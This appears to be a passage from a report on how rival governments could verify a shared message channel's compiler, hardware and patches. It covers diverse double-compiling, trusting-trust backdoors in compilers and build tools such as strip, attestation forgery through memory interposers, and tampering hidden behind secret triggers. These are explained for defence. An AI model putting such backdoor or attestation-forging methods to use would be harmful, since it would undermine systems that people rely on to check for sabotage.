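
Further rebuilding doesn't help.

Thompson rigged his compiler so that the Unix login program it compiled would accept an extra password. *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* recounts that a mistake at least partly exposed the compiler, because its binary grew by one byte every time someone rebuilt it. Its users noticed and experimented until they broke the part that copied itself, though Thompson isn't sure they ever understood what they had found.

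In 2015 criminals used a simpler version of this attack. They persuaded developers to download a counterfeit copy of Xcode, Apple's programming tools, which added malicious code to apps built with it. The security company FireEye estimated that this affected more than 4,000 apps. The counterfeit didn't copy itself into new compilers, so a developer could get rid of it by installing the genuine tools.

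### Compiling the compiler twice

In 1998 the programmer Henry Spencer posted a short description of how to use a second compiler to catch a rigged one. David Wheeler developed the idea into a method called diverse double-compiling. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) gives a computer-checked proof that the method works under stated assumptions.

Let `A` be the binary of the suspect compiler, `s` its source code and `T` an unrelated compiler. `T(s)` means the binary that `T` produces from `s`. In the simplest case, where `A` is supposed to have compiled itself, State B takes four steps:

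1. Compile `s` with the suspect compiler and check that `A(s) = A`. If it doesn't, some setting or date isn't under control, and State B has to fix that first. A rigged compiler passes this check.
2. Compile `s` with the unrelated compiler to get `A1 = T(s)`.
3. Compile `s` again with the result to get `A2 = A1(s)`.
4. Compare `A2` with `A`, bit for bit.

`A1` will almost never match `A`, even if everyone is honest, because a different compiler produced it. Suppose `T` writes code that doubles a number by multiplying it by 2, while `s` describes a compiler that writes code that adds the number to itself. `T` produced `A1`, so `A1`'s own instructions contain multiplications. But `A1` follows the rules in `s`, so the code it writes uses additions. `A2` therefore contains additions, just as `A` does.

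In general, `A1` and an honest `A` are two translations of the same source code. One may be slower, but given the same input they produce the same output. Together with the first step, this gives

`A2 = A1(s) = A(s) = A`

The middle part of this equation holds only if `A` does what `s` describes. If `A` contains a self-copying backdoor, `A(s)` contains it too, but `A1(s)` doesn't, so `A2` and `A` differ. State B can then look for the cause in the bytes that don't match.

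If State A built `A` with a different compiler, `P`, State B also needs the source code of `P`. State B compiles that source code with `T`, then uses the resulting compiler to compile `s`.

The two states need a common compiler if they want matching hashes, so State B can't simply compile the message program with `T` and ignore `A`. Wheeler also points out that if State B relied on `T` alone, an attacker would have to rig only that compiler, whereas defeating the comparison requires rigging both.

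### What the comparison assumes

A match is good evidence only under these conditions:

- `T` doesn't contain a backdoor that would put the same hidden code into `A1` or `A2`. It may contain any other backdoor.
- `T` can compile `s` correctly. If `s` uses unusual extensions of its language, `T` has to support them.
- The compiler that `s` describes always gives the same output for the same input. It needs a reproducible build, in other words.
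- The computers and tools used for the test don't interfere with it, and the `A` that State B tests is the `A` it later uses.

Even then, State B has learned only that the binary matches the source code. If `s` itself contains a backdoor, `A`, `A1` and `A2` will all have it. In 2016 users discovered that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was adding telemetry calls to the programs it compiled. Wheeler notes that his method typically wouldn't detect this kind of addition.

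Somebody therefore has to read `s`, so the size of the compiler matters. GCC has millions of lines of code, while the Tiny C Compiler (tcc) has tens of thousands. Programs compiled with tcc run slower, but a program that sends 512-byte messages doesn't need the extra speed. If two governments agree on a small compiler, they have less code to read and more compilers to choose from as `T`.

### The tests on tcc, Lisp and GCC

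Wheeler first tried the method on tcc, with GCC as `T`, and the files didn't match because of two mistakes in tcc. One was that tcc stored the number 0.0 in 12 bytes but set only 10 of them, so the other two bytes contained whatever happened to be in memory. The last byte was c9 in the copy of tcc that GCC had compiled and 00 in the copy that tcc had compiled. After Wheeler worked around both mistakes, the files were identical.

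A second test used two small Lisp compilers, one unmodified and one rigged. Both translated an ordinary program correctly, and both could reproduce themselves from the clean source code. The method confirmed the unmodified compiler and detected the rigged one. The extra code in the rigged binary referred to a login program, which a compiler would not normally need to check for.

Wheeler then applied the method to GCC 3.0.4, with a compiler from Intel as `T`. He had wanted to check the GCC binary in Fedora, a version of Linux, but its developers hadn't recorded enough information to rebuild it, so he built his own. At first, his binary differed from the one the method produced, partly because GCC's build process had copied a library from an earlier stage instead of recompiling it, which mixed the work of two compilers. Once he corrected this, the two binaries matched bit for bit. The test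 covered the C compiler but not other tools, such as the linker, which joins compiled pieces into one program.

All the mismatches on tcc and GCC had innocent causes, and some took a long time to find. If State A and State B first ran this test during a quarrel, a single mismatched byte could look like proof of sabotage. They should choose the compiler and resolve any mismatches while relations are calm.

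Others have since used the method. The developers of GNU Mes, a small C compiler, built it on three versions of Linux with three versions of GCC, and later with tcc as well, and got the same binary each time. Wheeler welcomed this but thought it increased confidence only to a limited extent, because the three Linux systems shared so many parts. He also lists a 2018 thesis in which Yrjan Skrimstad put a backdoor in a Go compiler and detected it using three other compilers.

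### A second compiler from each capital

This method suits rival governments because each can supply its own `T`. Suppose they agree to build the message program with compiler `A`. State A checks it with a compiler of its choice, `T_A`, and State B does the same with `T_B`. Each runs the test at home and commits to the hash of its `A2`, as it did with the message program. If both hashes match the hash of `A`, both accept the compiler.

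If State A rigged both `A` and `T_A`, its own test would find nothing, but State B's test would still expose the backdoor unless `T_B` contained a matching one. State B therefore doesn't have to trust `T_A`, or even see it. State A is protected in the same way if State B cheats. To deceive both states, a third country would have to get matching backdoors into all three compilers.

State B also has the advantage of choosing last, because State A has to hand over `A` before it knows what `T_B` will be. State B can pick several compilers, or write one and never show it to anybody. Wheeler observes that this reverses the usual situation in computer security, where the defender has to protect everything and the attacker needs only one gap. Here the attacker has to rig every compiler that State B might choose, and all of these backdoors have to lead to exactly the same bytes.

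### Compilers with common ancestors

This argument is weaker if the compilers are related, and many are. Most C compilers in wide use today belong to one of two open-source families, GCC and LLVM. Huawei's BiSheng compiler and Intel's replacement for the compiler in Wheeler's test are both based on LLVM. The test proves little if State A proposes GCC and State B checks it with a national compiler that is just a renamed copy of GCC.

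Reviewers can read shared source code, so it matters less than it may seem. A hidden backdoor can pass from one compiler binary to the next, so State B has to ask which compiler built `T_B`, which compiler built that one, and so on. LLVM has its own source code, but its developers first built it with GCC. A GCC binary rigged decades ago could in principle have passed matching backdoors to both compiler families.

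Such a backdoor would have a hard time surviving, because it has to detect a compiler's source code to copy itself, and programmers have since rewritten much of that code. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (Malka, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) accepts this point about compilers but shows that backdoors in other build tools don't have this weakness.

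Malka and colleagues altered strip, a tool that removes unneeded information from finished programs. Since strip works on binaries, the altered version didn't have to detect any source code. They put it among the roughly twenty ready-made programs from which NixOS, a version of Linux, builds everything else. Each later copy of strip came out altered, although its source code was clean. They then built a complete graphical installer and ran 3,791 of its programs. All except Firefox, whose build skips strip, printed the harmless message they had used as a marker. None of the system's functional tests failed.

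Diverse double-compiling would miss this if both sides of the comparison used the same `strip`. Wheeler's remedy is to treat the other tools, and if necessary the operating system, as part of the compiler under test and to check them against different ones. State B should therefore run `T_B` on a different system with its own build tools. The two states can also leave `strip` out of the build, since a small program hardly benefits from it. But Malka and colleagues found that another tool, `patchelf`, could also carry the attack, as perhaps could even the commands that copy and install files.

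To get a less closely related `T_B`, State B could run an old compiler from an archive on an old computer with a different kind of processor, or it could write a new compiler. The new compiler must be compiled too, but an old backdoor is unlikely to detect a program written after it. `T_B` can be slow and primitive because it only has to translate one program correctly.

The choice of `A` affects how hard this is. *Maintaining GCC 4.7* (Reiche, 2024) states that GCC 4.7 was the last version anyone could build with only a C compiler. Newer versions also need a compiler for C++, a much larger language, so writing a `T` for them would take far more work.

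### Starting from 357 bytes

Another approach is to do without a ready-made compiler. Programmers start with a program so small that a person can check every byte, and use it to build a slightly more capable one, and so on up to a modern compiler. This is called bootstrapping. Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* announced in 2023 that the developers of Guix, the build tool that Bitcoin Core uses, had traced more than 22,000 software packages back to a seed of 357 bytes. The main steps are:

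| Program | What it does |
| --- | --- |
| hex0, the 357-byte seed | Turns pairs of typed digits into bytes |
| hex1, hex2 and M0 | Let people write labels and named instructions instead of digits |
| cc_x86 and M2-Planet | Compile a small part of the language C |
| GNU Mes | Runs a C compiler that is good enough to build tcc |
| tcc | Compiles most C programs, including an old version of GCC |
| GCC 2.95.3, then newer versions | Build later compilers and the rest of the system |

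The first steps come from a project called stage0. The source code of its seed program, hex0, consists of digits with comments beside them. One line is `58`, the processor's code for taking a value off the stack, a kind of temporary storage. State B's experts could check the whole seed against the processor's manual in a day or so.

State B has to trust more than the seed, however. When Guix made the announcement, a 25 MB program called Guile, about 70,000 times as large as the seed, still controlled the first steps. Those steps also ran on the Linux kernel. Another project, builder-hex0, is trying to remove the dependence on Linux with a tiny kernel that people can build from hex0. State B also has to read the source code at every step, since a backdoor there would get into everything built on it. Mes alone has about 5,000 lines of C, as many as State A's message program.

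*A fully reproducible C toolchain rooted on POSIX shell* (Huberdeau, 2026) offers a shorter route. It announces that a C compiler called pnut can build itself and tcc, another C compiler, from readable source files and a shell, the program that carries out typed commands. Pnut translates C into shell commands that people can read. *The Design of a Self-Compiling C Transpiler Targeting POSIX Shell* (2024) outlined a plan to continue the chain up to the latest GCC. So far it reaches tcc, and in February Huberdeau was still packaging the steps so that other people could repeat them.

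pnut would suit two governments because several independently written shells exist, such as bash, dash and zsh. Each state could run the same script in a different shell and compare the resulting copies of tcc. NLnet's *Pnut*, a page by the foundation that funds the project, describes this use of diverse double-compiling as a replacement for the usual binary seed. A shell is much larger than 357 bytes, and somebody probably compiled it with GCC. But a rigged shell would have to detect pnut's script and alter its output in exactly the same way as the other state's shell.

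A compiler that State B has built in one of these ways would also make a good `T_B`.

### Verified compilers

Some compilers come with a proof that they translate correctly. The best-known one for C is CompCert, whose developers used the proof checker Coq to prove that the assembly code it produces behaves as the source code requires.

This protects State B against a trick that diverse double-compiling can't detect. A compiler's source code may contain an accidental bug that makes it mistranslate one rare combination of instructions. State A could write its message program to include that combination. The program's source code would look correct, and only its binary would have a security hole. In 2015 three researchers used this method to plant a backdoor in sudo, a program that gives people an administrator's powers. All three binaries in Wheeler's comparison would contain the same compiler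 bug, so they would match. CompCert's proof rules out such bugs in the verified part of the compiler.

But the proof concerns CompCert's source code. *Certified Compilation based on Gödel Numbers* (de Oliveira Silva and Quintão Pereira, 2025) points out that the compiler's guarantees are void if someone has tampered with its binary. That binary comes from an ordinary OCaml compiler, which could be rigged. State B could check the OCaml compiler by diverse double-compiling or build it up from simpler programs. The Camlboot project has already combined the two methods for OCaml. The tools that turn the assembly code CompCert produces into a finished binary also lie outside the main proof.

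CakeML, a verified compiler for a language related to OCaml, closes most of this gap. Its developers ran the compiler on its own source code inside a proof checker, so the correctness proof covers the compiler's machine code as well as its source. State B then has to trust the proof checker and the description of the processor instead of an earlier compiler. But State A would have to write its program in CakeML's language, which few programmers know.

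de Oliveira Silva and Quintão Pereira propose checking each translation instead of the compiler. Their method turns a program into a number. Every symbol has a code, and every position in the program has a prime number. If `a` has the code 4, `+` has 3 and `b` has 7, then `a + b` becomes

`2⁴ × 3³ × 5⁷ = 33,750,000`

Since every whole number has only one set of prime factors, nobody can change the program without changing its number. One tool calculates the number from the source code, and another calculates it from the compiled instructions. If State A's compiler had added twenty lines, the second number would have extra prime factors. The number for a real program would be enormous, so the tools store it as a list of factors, which grows only in proportion to the program's length.

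Each state could write both tools itself and ignore where the compiler came from. But the prototype handles only a subset of C and compiles only for a simplified version of the RISC-V processor family. The method also relies on each statement producing a recognizable pattern of instructions, so it would probably reject the output of a compiler that rearranges code for speed.

A proof about the message program's machine code, like those described earlier for seL4 and Signal's protocol, removes the need to trust the compiler.

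### Reading the binary

For a program this small, State B can also have specialists read the binary. If each of the 5,000 lines becomes five instructions, the binary would have 25,000 instructions. One person reading 200 an hour would need 125 hours, or about three weeks.

This is easier than analyzing an unknown binary, because the specialists have the source code. They only have to match each group of instructions to a line of it. The two states can help by switching off the compiler's optimizations, which keeps the instructions for each line together. The twenty lines that leak State B's key would show up as about a hundred instructions that match no line in the source code.

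The specialists will use a disassembler, a program that displays the bytes as readable instructions. A rigged disassembler could leave out suspicious instructions, so they should use two from different sources and compare the output. They also have to read the library code the compiler adds, which can easily be longer than the program itself unless State A has kept it to a minimum. AI models could do a first pass. In the tests described earlier, models found only about half of the backdoors in binaries, but they didn't have the source code for comparison.

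The specialists can read the binary without a second compiler or any assumption about its ancestors. But they have to read it again whenever State A changes the program, whereas a compiler that has passed Wheeler's test can build any number of later versions.

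## Confirming that the machine runs the audited program

State B can install the binary it now trusts on its own computer, but not on the computer in State A's capital or on a relay the two states share in a network like CATALINK's.

State B can't confirm which program such a machine is running by requesting the program's hash, because a rigged program can return the agreed hash. State B needs either to get a response that a rigged program couldn't produce or to examine the device.

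### How a chip vouches for a program

Attestation is an attempt to provide such an answer. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, describe how it works on server processors from the American company AMD. SEV-SNP turns a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, into an enclave. A small security processor on the same chip holds keys that the machine's other software can't read. If State A's computer has such a chip, the check takes five steps:

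1. As the virtual machine loads, the security processor hashes its memory page by page. Each new hash covers the previous hash, the page's contents and its place in memory. The final value, the measurement, changes if State A alters one byte or loads the pages in a different order.
2. State B sends a random number that it has never used before. The program passes this to the security processor, along with a hash of the key it will use for the connection.
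3. The security processor puts the measurement, the random number, the key's hash and its own firmware version into a report of about 1,000 bytes. It signs the report with a key derived from secrets that AMD burned into the chip at the factory.
4. State B checks that the key belongs to a real AMD chip. AMD's root key vouches for an intermediate key, which vouches for the key of this particular chip. State B has to keep its own copy of AMD's public root key, or someone on the network could substitute a false one.
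5. State B compares the measurement with the agreed one. It also checks that the random number is there, so that State A can't replay an old report, and that the firmware has no known flaws.

As well as the message program, the measurement covers the virtual machine's firmware, operating system kernel and start-up settings, so the two states have to agree on all of these and build them reproducibly. If State A's 5,000-line program runs on ordinary Linux, a matching measurement mostly covers tens of millions of lines of code that neither state has audited.

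The report also describes only what the machine loaded at the start. If State A later breaks into the program through a flaw, new reports will still show the approved measurement. The reports don't cover files that the program reads from disk after starting, either.

### Relying on the chip maker

With attestation, State B doesn't have to take State A's word for what the computer runs, but it does have to trust AMD to build chips without backdoors, write sound firmware and protect its root keys. Asad and colleagues, who work for a company in this business, call this "concentrated trust in one" party. That suits a bank that rents computers from a cloud company and has no reason to distrust AMD.

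It suits Beijing much less. Anyone who controlled AMD's signing keys could create a key on an ordinary computer, certify that it belonged to a genuine chip, and use it to sign any report. If Washington gained control of the signing keys by court order or theft, it could send Chinese officials a valid report from a machine running a rigged program. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but Beijing cannot rule it out. Intel, which makes the main competing technology, is American too. Chinese companies such as Hygon sell processors with similar features, but Washington would object to those for the same reason.

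The two states could run the program on two machines, one with each country's chip, and accept an answer only if both machines give it. This makes misreporting harder, because a false answer from a rigged chip would be accepted only if the other chip gave the same one. But it also makes leaks more likely, because both chips handle the secrets and either could leak them.

### Attacks on enclaves in 2025 and 2026

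Even an honest chip maker may be unable to protect a chip from people who have physical access to it. In September and October 2025, researchers published three attacks (WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail) that use an interposer, a small circuit board inserted between a computer's memory and the slot it plugs into. The processor encrypts what it stores in memory, but the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same value. An attacker who watches which encrypted values recur can gradually work out what they stand for. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) identifies this repetition as a main cause of both Battering RAM and TEE.fail.

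The secrets at risk include the keys that sign attestation reports. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, anyone with physical access to a server and about $1,000 of equipment could extract signing keys from Intel's system and forge reports that pass the standard checks.

Neither manufacturer promised a fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said AMD planned no countermeasures. The companies designed these products for cloud customers, whose provider guards the building, but in State A's capital the guards work for State A. Sakurai thinks waiting for a hardware fix is unrealistic, because it would require a new encryption engine inside the processor. Intel once sold a consumer version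 that resisted such attacks by changing the encryption with every write, but dropped it partly because of its performance.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates another attack, which uses a cheap interposer to drop some writes to memory. The processor then reads old data as if it were current, because the encryption hides the data but doesn't show how recent it is. Installing the device takes minutes. The attack affects both Intel and AMD enclaves, and the researchers used it to forge attestation reports on Intel's TDX. They coordinated disclosure with both companies.

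Other attacks don't require anyone to open the computer. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used software alone to extract the secret from which AMD's first SEV-SNP chips derive their signing keys. Asad and colleagues note that AMD has patched the flaw the attack started from. *Mior* (2026) describes another software attack on SEV-SNP, in which the machine's operator redirects the security processor's memory traffic to a device the operator controls. The start-up checks pass, but important protections are never switched on, and the operator can again forge reports.

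State A could also leave the chip alone and divert State B's connection to a different machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reported on a study, led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, of seven ways to tie an attestation report to a connection. None of them prevented this kind of diversion. State A could keep one clean computer to answer State B's checks while a rigged one handled the messages.

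Sakurai's remedy is a certificate in which an organization confirms that it has custody of a particular chip. Checking the certificate takes about five milliseconds. AMD has a comparable scheme for cloud companies, and Intel has proposed one for owners in general. Sakurai's certificate would reassure a customer who trusts the organization, but it would only prove to State B that its adversary has the chip.

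Newer chips may resist some kinds of tampering. Amir (2026), in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, reported that AMD is building protection into the back of the silicon, but this wouldn't stop an interposer, which sits outside the chip. Vendors also discontinue enclave technologies. Intel will phase out SGX, the older of its two enclave technologies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. Governments that had built a channel on SGX would have to start their hardware audit again.

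An incident channel can avoid enclaves, as the two-device design does, but governments may need enclaves to test each other's AI models.

### The Oxford study on verifying hardware

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led study, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) examined how rival states could check each other's compliance with AI agreements. They concluded that states can mutually verify software by attestation, but only after showing that the underlying hardware is sound. They warned that, for competent states, "unrestricted physical access to hardware undermines all potential hardware governance". The researchers would assume that any system has vulnerabilities unless it has survived years or decades of intense scrutiny.

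State B can't inspect an advanced chip after manufacture and establish that it is sound. Such a chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and nobody knows how to image them all without destroying the chip. A laboratory can photograph the top layer through a microscope, grind it off, photograph the next, and so on, though Harack and colleagues aren't sure that even this is feasible for a whole chip. At best, State B would learn about a chip that it can no longer use. It would learn little about the one in State A's computer, because there is no known way to prove that two such chips are identical.

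The alternative is to watch the chip being made. Engineers from both states would check the design, follow it through the factory and watch the finished chip until someone installs it. But leading companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips, and TSMC, which makes them, depend on trade secrets that the inspectors might learn. Their governments would probably treat exposing those secrets as a threat to national security. Harack and colleagues think joint production could work if someone finds a way to verify each step without revealing the secrets, but no such method exists yet.

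Laboratories can reliably image a simple chip that has a single layer and much larger transistors than modern chips have. Such a chip will be slow, but speed hardly matters for sending 512-byte messages, though it matters a great deal for training AI models.

If the two states can't agree on any piece of hardware, Harack and colleagues suggest installing two independently designed devices side by side. Suppose the states want a record of everything that enters a computer in State A's capital. State A's device and State B's device both hash the incoming data, but only State A's device keeps a copy. If the hashes differ, at least one device is faulty or rigged. A third device from a neutral country could help show which. State A would still need to inspect State B's device to make sure it can send out only hashes.

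### Taking devices apart at random

Inspectors can use a method from arms control to destructively inspect devices that people still need. One state makes more copies than necessary, and the other picks some at random to take apart.

Suppose State A delivers 20 devices, one of which it has altered, and State B takes 10 apart. The first device that State B picks is clean with probability 19/20. If it is, 19 devices remain and 18 of them are clean, so the second is clean with probability 18/19. This continues to the tenth pick, at 10/11. State B misses the altered device only if every pick is clean:

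`19/20 × 18/19 × … × 10/11 = 10/20`

All the numbers in between cancel, so State B has a 50% chance of catching the tampering. In general, taking apart k of N devices finds a single altered one with probability k/N. If State A has altered two of the 20, State B misses both with probability 10/20 × 9/19, or about 24%, and finds at least one about 76% of the time.

Taking apart ten of the 20 devices catches a single altered one only half the time, but State A also needs that device to end up in use. Suppose State B first draws one device for the channel and then takes apart ten of the others. If State A altered one device, it has a 5% chance that State B will use it and a 50% chance of being caught. Altering two lowers its chance of success to 2/20 × 9/19, or about 4.7%, because the inspectors must also miss the second. If State B took apart only one device, however, State A could alter ten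 and succeed with probability 10/20 × 10/19, or about 26%.

The result is worse if all the devices that survive inspection go into service, for example as relays. If one of the 20 devices has been altered, there is then a 50% chance that it is in the network. Harack and colleagues point out that one altered device may be enough if it sits inside a boundary that protects everyone's secrets, and they consider later inspections no real safeguard in that case.

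These figures also assume that inspectors recognize every alteration they examine. If they recognize only 80% of alterations, the 50% chance of detection falls to 40%. State A must hand over all 20 devices before the draw, and the two states should draw the numbers jointly, using commitments, so that neither can control the choice. State A may also want some of the unused copies, to check that State B hasn't tampered with them since delivery.

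### Old processors, common boards and open designs

Inspectors will recognize more alterations in a simple device. In 2019 the physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser proposed building warhead detectors from vintage electronics. They used the 6502, a processor from 1975 that powered the Apple II home computer. It has only a few thousand transistors, and enthusiasts have photographed and mapped all of them. A chip made decades before a treaty was conceived is also unlikely to contain a backdoor designed to defeat it.

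The 6502 carries out a few hundred thousand instructions a second. If encrypting 16 bytes took 10,000 instructions, encrypting a 512-byte message would take 320,000 instructions, or about a second. Memory is the tighter limit. The processor can address only 64 KB, and a program of 25,000 instructions, at two or three bytes each, would fill 50 to 75 KB. State A would probably have to shorten its program, which would also make it easier to audit.

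State B could instead choose a board that many other people buy. Arms control researchers have built a prototype detector around the Red Pitaya, a small measuring computer popular with laboratories and hobbyists. State B can send someone to buy a few from ordinary shops in several countries, without saying what they are for. To rig those boards, State A would have to reach the manufacturer and alter a large share of its output, which other customers might notice. But the main chip is far too complex to inspect fully, and an American company designed it.

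Ron Minnich, who founded the open start-up software project now called coreboot, proposes using open hardware, whose complete designs are public. State B's engineers can check the designs for hidden functions as they do source code. In 2017 Minnich drew attention to a second processor inside Intel's chips that runs its own operating system, largely outside the owner's control. An open design would let people see such a component and remove it. State B would still have to confirm that the factory followed the published design, so open hardware works best when the chips are simple enough to image or are selected at random.

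### Seals and joint custody

A device that passed inspection can be altered afterwards, so the two states have to guard it. They can seal the screws cheaply with glitter paint. The flakes settle in a random pattern that is hard to copy, and inspectors can compare the seal with an earlier photograph on their next visit. Cameras can watch the device continuously. The device can also answer a cryptographic challenge every few seconds, which leaves State A little time to open it unnoticed, as long as State A hasn't copied its key.

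Several safeguards together can be much stronger than any one of them, but, as with repeated code reviews, only if their failures are independent. In an example by Harack and colleagues, a cheater with a 20% chance of defeating one mechanism and a 5% chance of defeating another has a 1% chance of defeating both. That calculation assumes independence, which may not hold in State A's capital, where the same intelligence service would attack both the camera and the seal.

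Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, are more pessimistic. They assume that a host country can defeat most seals, locks and passwords without leaving a trace, and they describe how the New START treaty between the United States and Russia gave hosts the opportunity to do so. Inspectors who brought their own equipment had to send it, or copies of it, 30 days in advance. The host could spend eight hours examining and partly dismantling it with an inspector present, and stored it in its own facility between uses. The host needed this access to certify the equipment, but the more time it had alone with the equipment, the less reliably the inspector could authenticate it.

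Joint custody limits that time. The two states could keep a shared device in a room with two locks, or in a neutral country, and open it only when both are present. For a message channel, State B could put the receiving device in its embassy in State A's capital, where its own staff would guard it. The staff would then have to carry each warning to the ministry by hand.

### Comparing a device with a trusted reference

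If State A has had time alone with a device, State B can test whether the device still behaves as before. Berkeley Lab's *Using Fuzz Testing to Detect Software Tampering* describes existing methods as outdated and easy for a motivated adversary to defeat. With funding from the agency in charge of America's nuclear weapons, Vavrek and colleagues developed a method called differential fuzz testing. It feeds the device random inputs, as all fuzz testing does, and compares the responses with those of a trusted reference.

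In the first experiment, the team connected a gamma-ray detector to a small computer and placed a weak caesium source beside it. They took 100 reference measurements of 30 seconds each, with random settings for the detector and, in one test, a random time on the computer's clock. They then tampered with the software, repeated the measurements with the same 100 settings and compared each pair of results. An inspector would keep the settings secret from the host.

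Radioactive decay is random, so two honest measurements never match exactly. The detector sorts gamma rays by energy into 1,024 channels. If one measurement counts a rays in a channel and the other counts b, the team calculates

`(a − b)² / (a + b)`

and averages this over all the channels. Chance alone gives an average of about 1. A channel with 1,000 counts in one measurement and 1,030 in the other contributes only 0.4, but if tampering raises 1,000 to 1,100, it contributes 4.8.

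The first kind of tampering worked only between 2 and 3 p.m., the time of the imaginary inspection. It duplicated 10% of the detected rays, so a host could remove 10% of a warhead's nuclear material without changing the result. The team replaced a library function while the measuring program was running and left the program's source code unchanged, so hashing the source code would not have exposed the change. The random clock times ranged from 1 to 4 p.m., and about a third of them activated the tampering. Of the 100 comparisons, 38 exceeded the alarm threshold of 2. None did when the team repeated the test on an untouched system.

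The second kind of malicious code compared the total count with the value that a genuine warhead should give, and added or dropped rays to make up the difference. Random detector settings change the total, so the code kept correcting sound measurements. This time 70 of the 100 comparisons exceeded the threshold, which the team had raised from 2 to 4 because the detector's response had drifted more, probably with the temperature. The untouched system gave one apparent false alarm, on the first measurement, perhaps because the detector had just started up.

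This method requires a reference recorded before the host had the device. If an inspector later thinks of a new test, it is too late to record a reference for it. *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers* (Li, Vavrek and Peisert, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing the suspect detector with a different one, a "golden copy" that would never leave the inspector's laboratory. The team used three detectors from two manufacturers, including one detector from 1985 or earlier. The tampering was active only on Sundays and gave each ray a 50% chance of being counted twice. The team set the clock to random times within the past week, so about one measurement in seven triggered the tampering.

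Measurements from different honest detectors varied far more than repeated measurements from one detector. Most comparisons without active tampering gave values between about 3 and 15, so a fixed threshold no longer worked. But when Li and colleagues plotted the values against one of the detector's settings, the honest measurements formed a curve and the tampered ones were clearly above it for every pair they tested. However, they judged the plots by eye, and the tampering duplicated half the rays, a much cruder change than the 10% in the first experiment. They haven't yet measured how small a change the method can detect or how often a damaged but honest detector would raise an alarm.

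A message device is easier to compare if the agreed format fixes every byte it sends. State B can then investigate a single differing bit without needing statistics. State B can also compare each device's running time and memory use, since hidden code has to do some extra work.

### Tampering that waits for a secret trigger

Random tests find tampering only if they happen to set it off. If a fraction f of the tests does so, the chance that n tests all miss it is (1 − f)ⁿ. The experiments chose triggers that random settings would hit often:

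| When the tampering is active | Fraction of tests that set it off | Chance that 100 tests reveal it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On Sundays, with random times from one week | 1 in 7 | Over 99.99% |
| In one particular hour, with random times from one year | 1 in 8,760 | About 1% |
| After one particular 16-byte sequence | 1 in 2^128 | Practically zero |
| When the detector sees plutonium, in tests that use only caesium | None | Zero |

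Vavrek and colleagues raised the plutonium case and suggested testing with standard samples of uranium and plutonium, although these are harder to handle than caesium. They also warned that malicious code might delete itself after the inspection, so an inspector should run the tests beforehand as well, if the treaty allows it. Volkswagen used a trigger of this kind for years in its diesel cars, whose software detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them.

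State A could make its device work correctly until it receives a message with a valid signature from State A's real key. State B doesn't have that key, so it could send random messages for years without setting off the tampering. State A could sign a few thousand random messages for the test, but it could leave out the one that sets off the tampering. State B can find such a trigger only by examining the program and the chip, which is much easier when the chip has a few thousand transistors than when it has tens of billions.

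## Changing audited code under time pressure

State B's audit applies to one package with one hash. If State A changes a single line, the reviewers' signed document no longer covers the program. Repeating the whole audit would take weeks at least, and attackers can be much faster. Greig (2026), in *Google*, described a flaw in software from BeyondTrust. One group was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups were doing so within a week.

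A patch can also show attackers where the flaw is, because they can compare the old version with the new one. Google's researchers suspect that attackers now use AI for this. State A can't keep its patch secret, since State B has to read it before agreeing to run it. State B then knows how to attack any copy that still has the flaw, including State A's.

### Record numbers of flaws and hurried patches

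By 13 November 2026, the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 software flaws published that year (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). Another count put the total for all of 2025 at 48,150. VulnCheck attributes most of this volume to people searching code with AI.

Repairs haven't kept up with the discovery of flaws. The May issue of the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported that Anthropic's model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, over 99% of which were still unpatched when the company announced them. By July, the company's Glasswing programme had found 6,202 serious flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects, and maintainers were overwhelmed, according to that month's *Policy Pulse*. About one in ten of the checked reports was wrong. *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) points out that AI can describe a suspected flaw quickly,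 but maintainers still have to recreate the conditions and find out whether anyone could exploit it.

Attackers use only a small share of these flaws, about 1.4% by VulnCheck's estimate. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) gives a similar figure for flaws that AI discovered. Most patches can therefore wait for a proper review. But these figures are averages over all software, and a hotline between rival governments is more likely to be attacked than most software. A 5,000-line program will contain few of these flaws itself, but if it runs on an ordinary operating system, the two states also have to deal with that system's flaws.

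Hurried patching can also cause failures. On 17 November, a network that NSA employees use to share classified information went down. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, attributed the outage to patches for a flaw in PHP, a programming language behind many websites (Price and Claman, 2026, *Jay Clayton addresses concerns amid widespread tech outages*). The NSA mentioned only "scheduled routine maintenance" (ABC News, 2026, *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns*). The network appeared to be working again three days later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say*).

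Several unrelated outages that week made people suspect a foreign attack. Matishak (2026) reported in *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech* that the Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, wanted companies to start warning customers before big upgrades because the surprise was causing fear. Rival governments have even more reason to warn each other before upgrades. If State A's device goes silent for an hour without notice, State B may wonder whether State A cut the link on purpose.

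### A routine patch

The two states should agree on a patch procedure before they start using the program. For an ordinary correction, it could have seven steps:

1. State A sends the complete new package and explains the change. State B works out the difference between the two packages itself, because a list from State A could leave out a line.
2. Both sides agree which requirements, functions and proofs the change affects.
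3. Reviewers from each state read the changed code and everything it affects.
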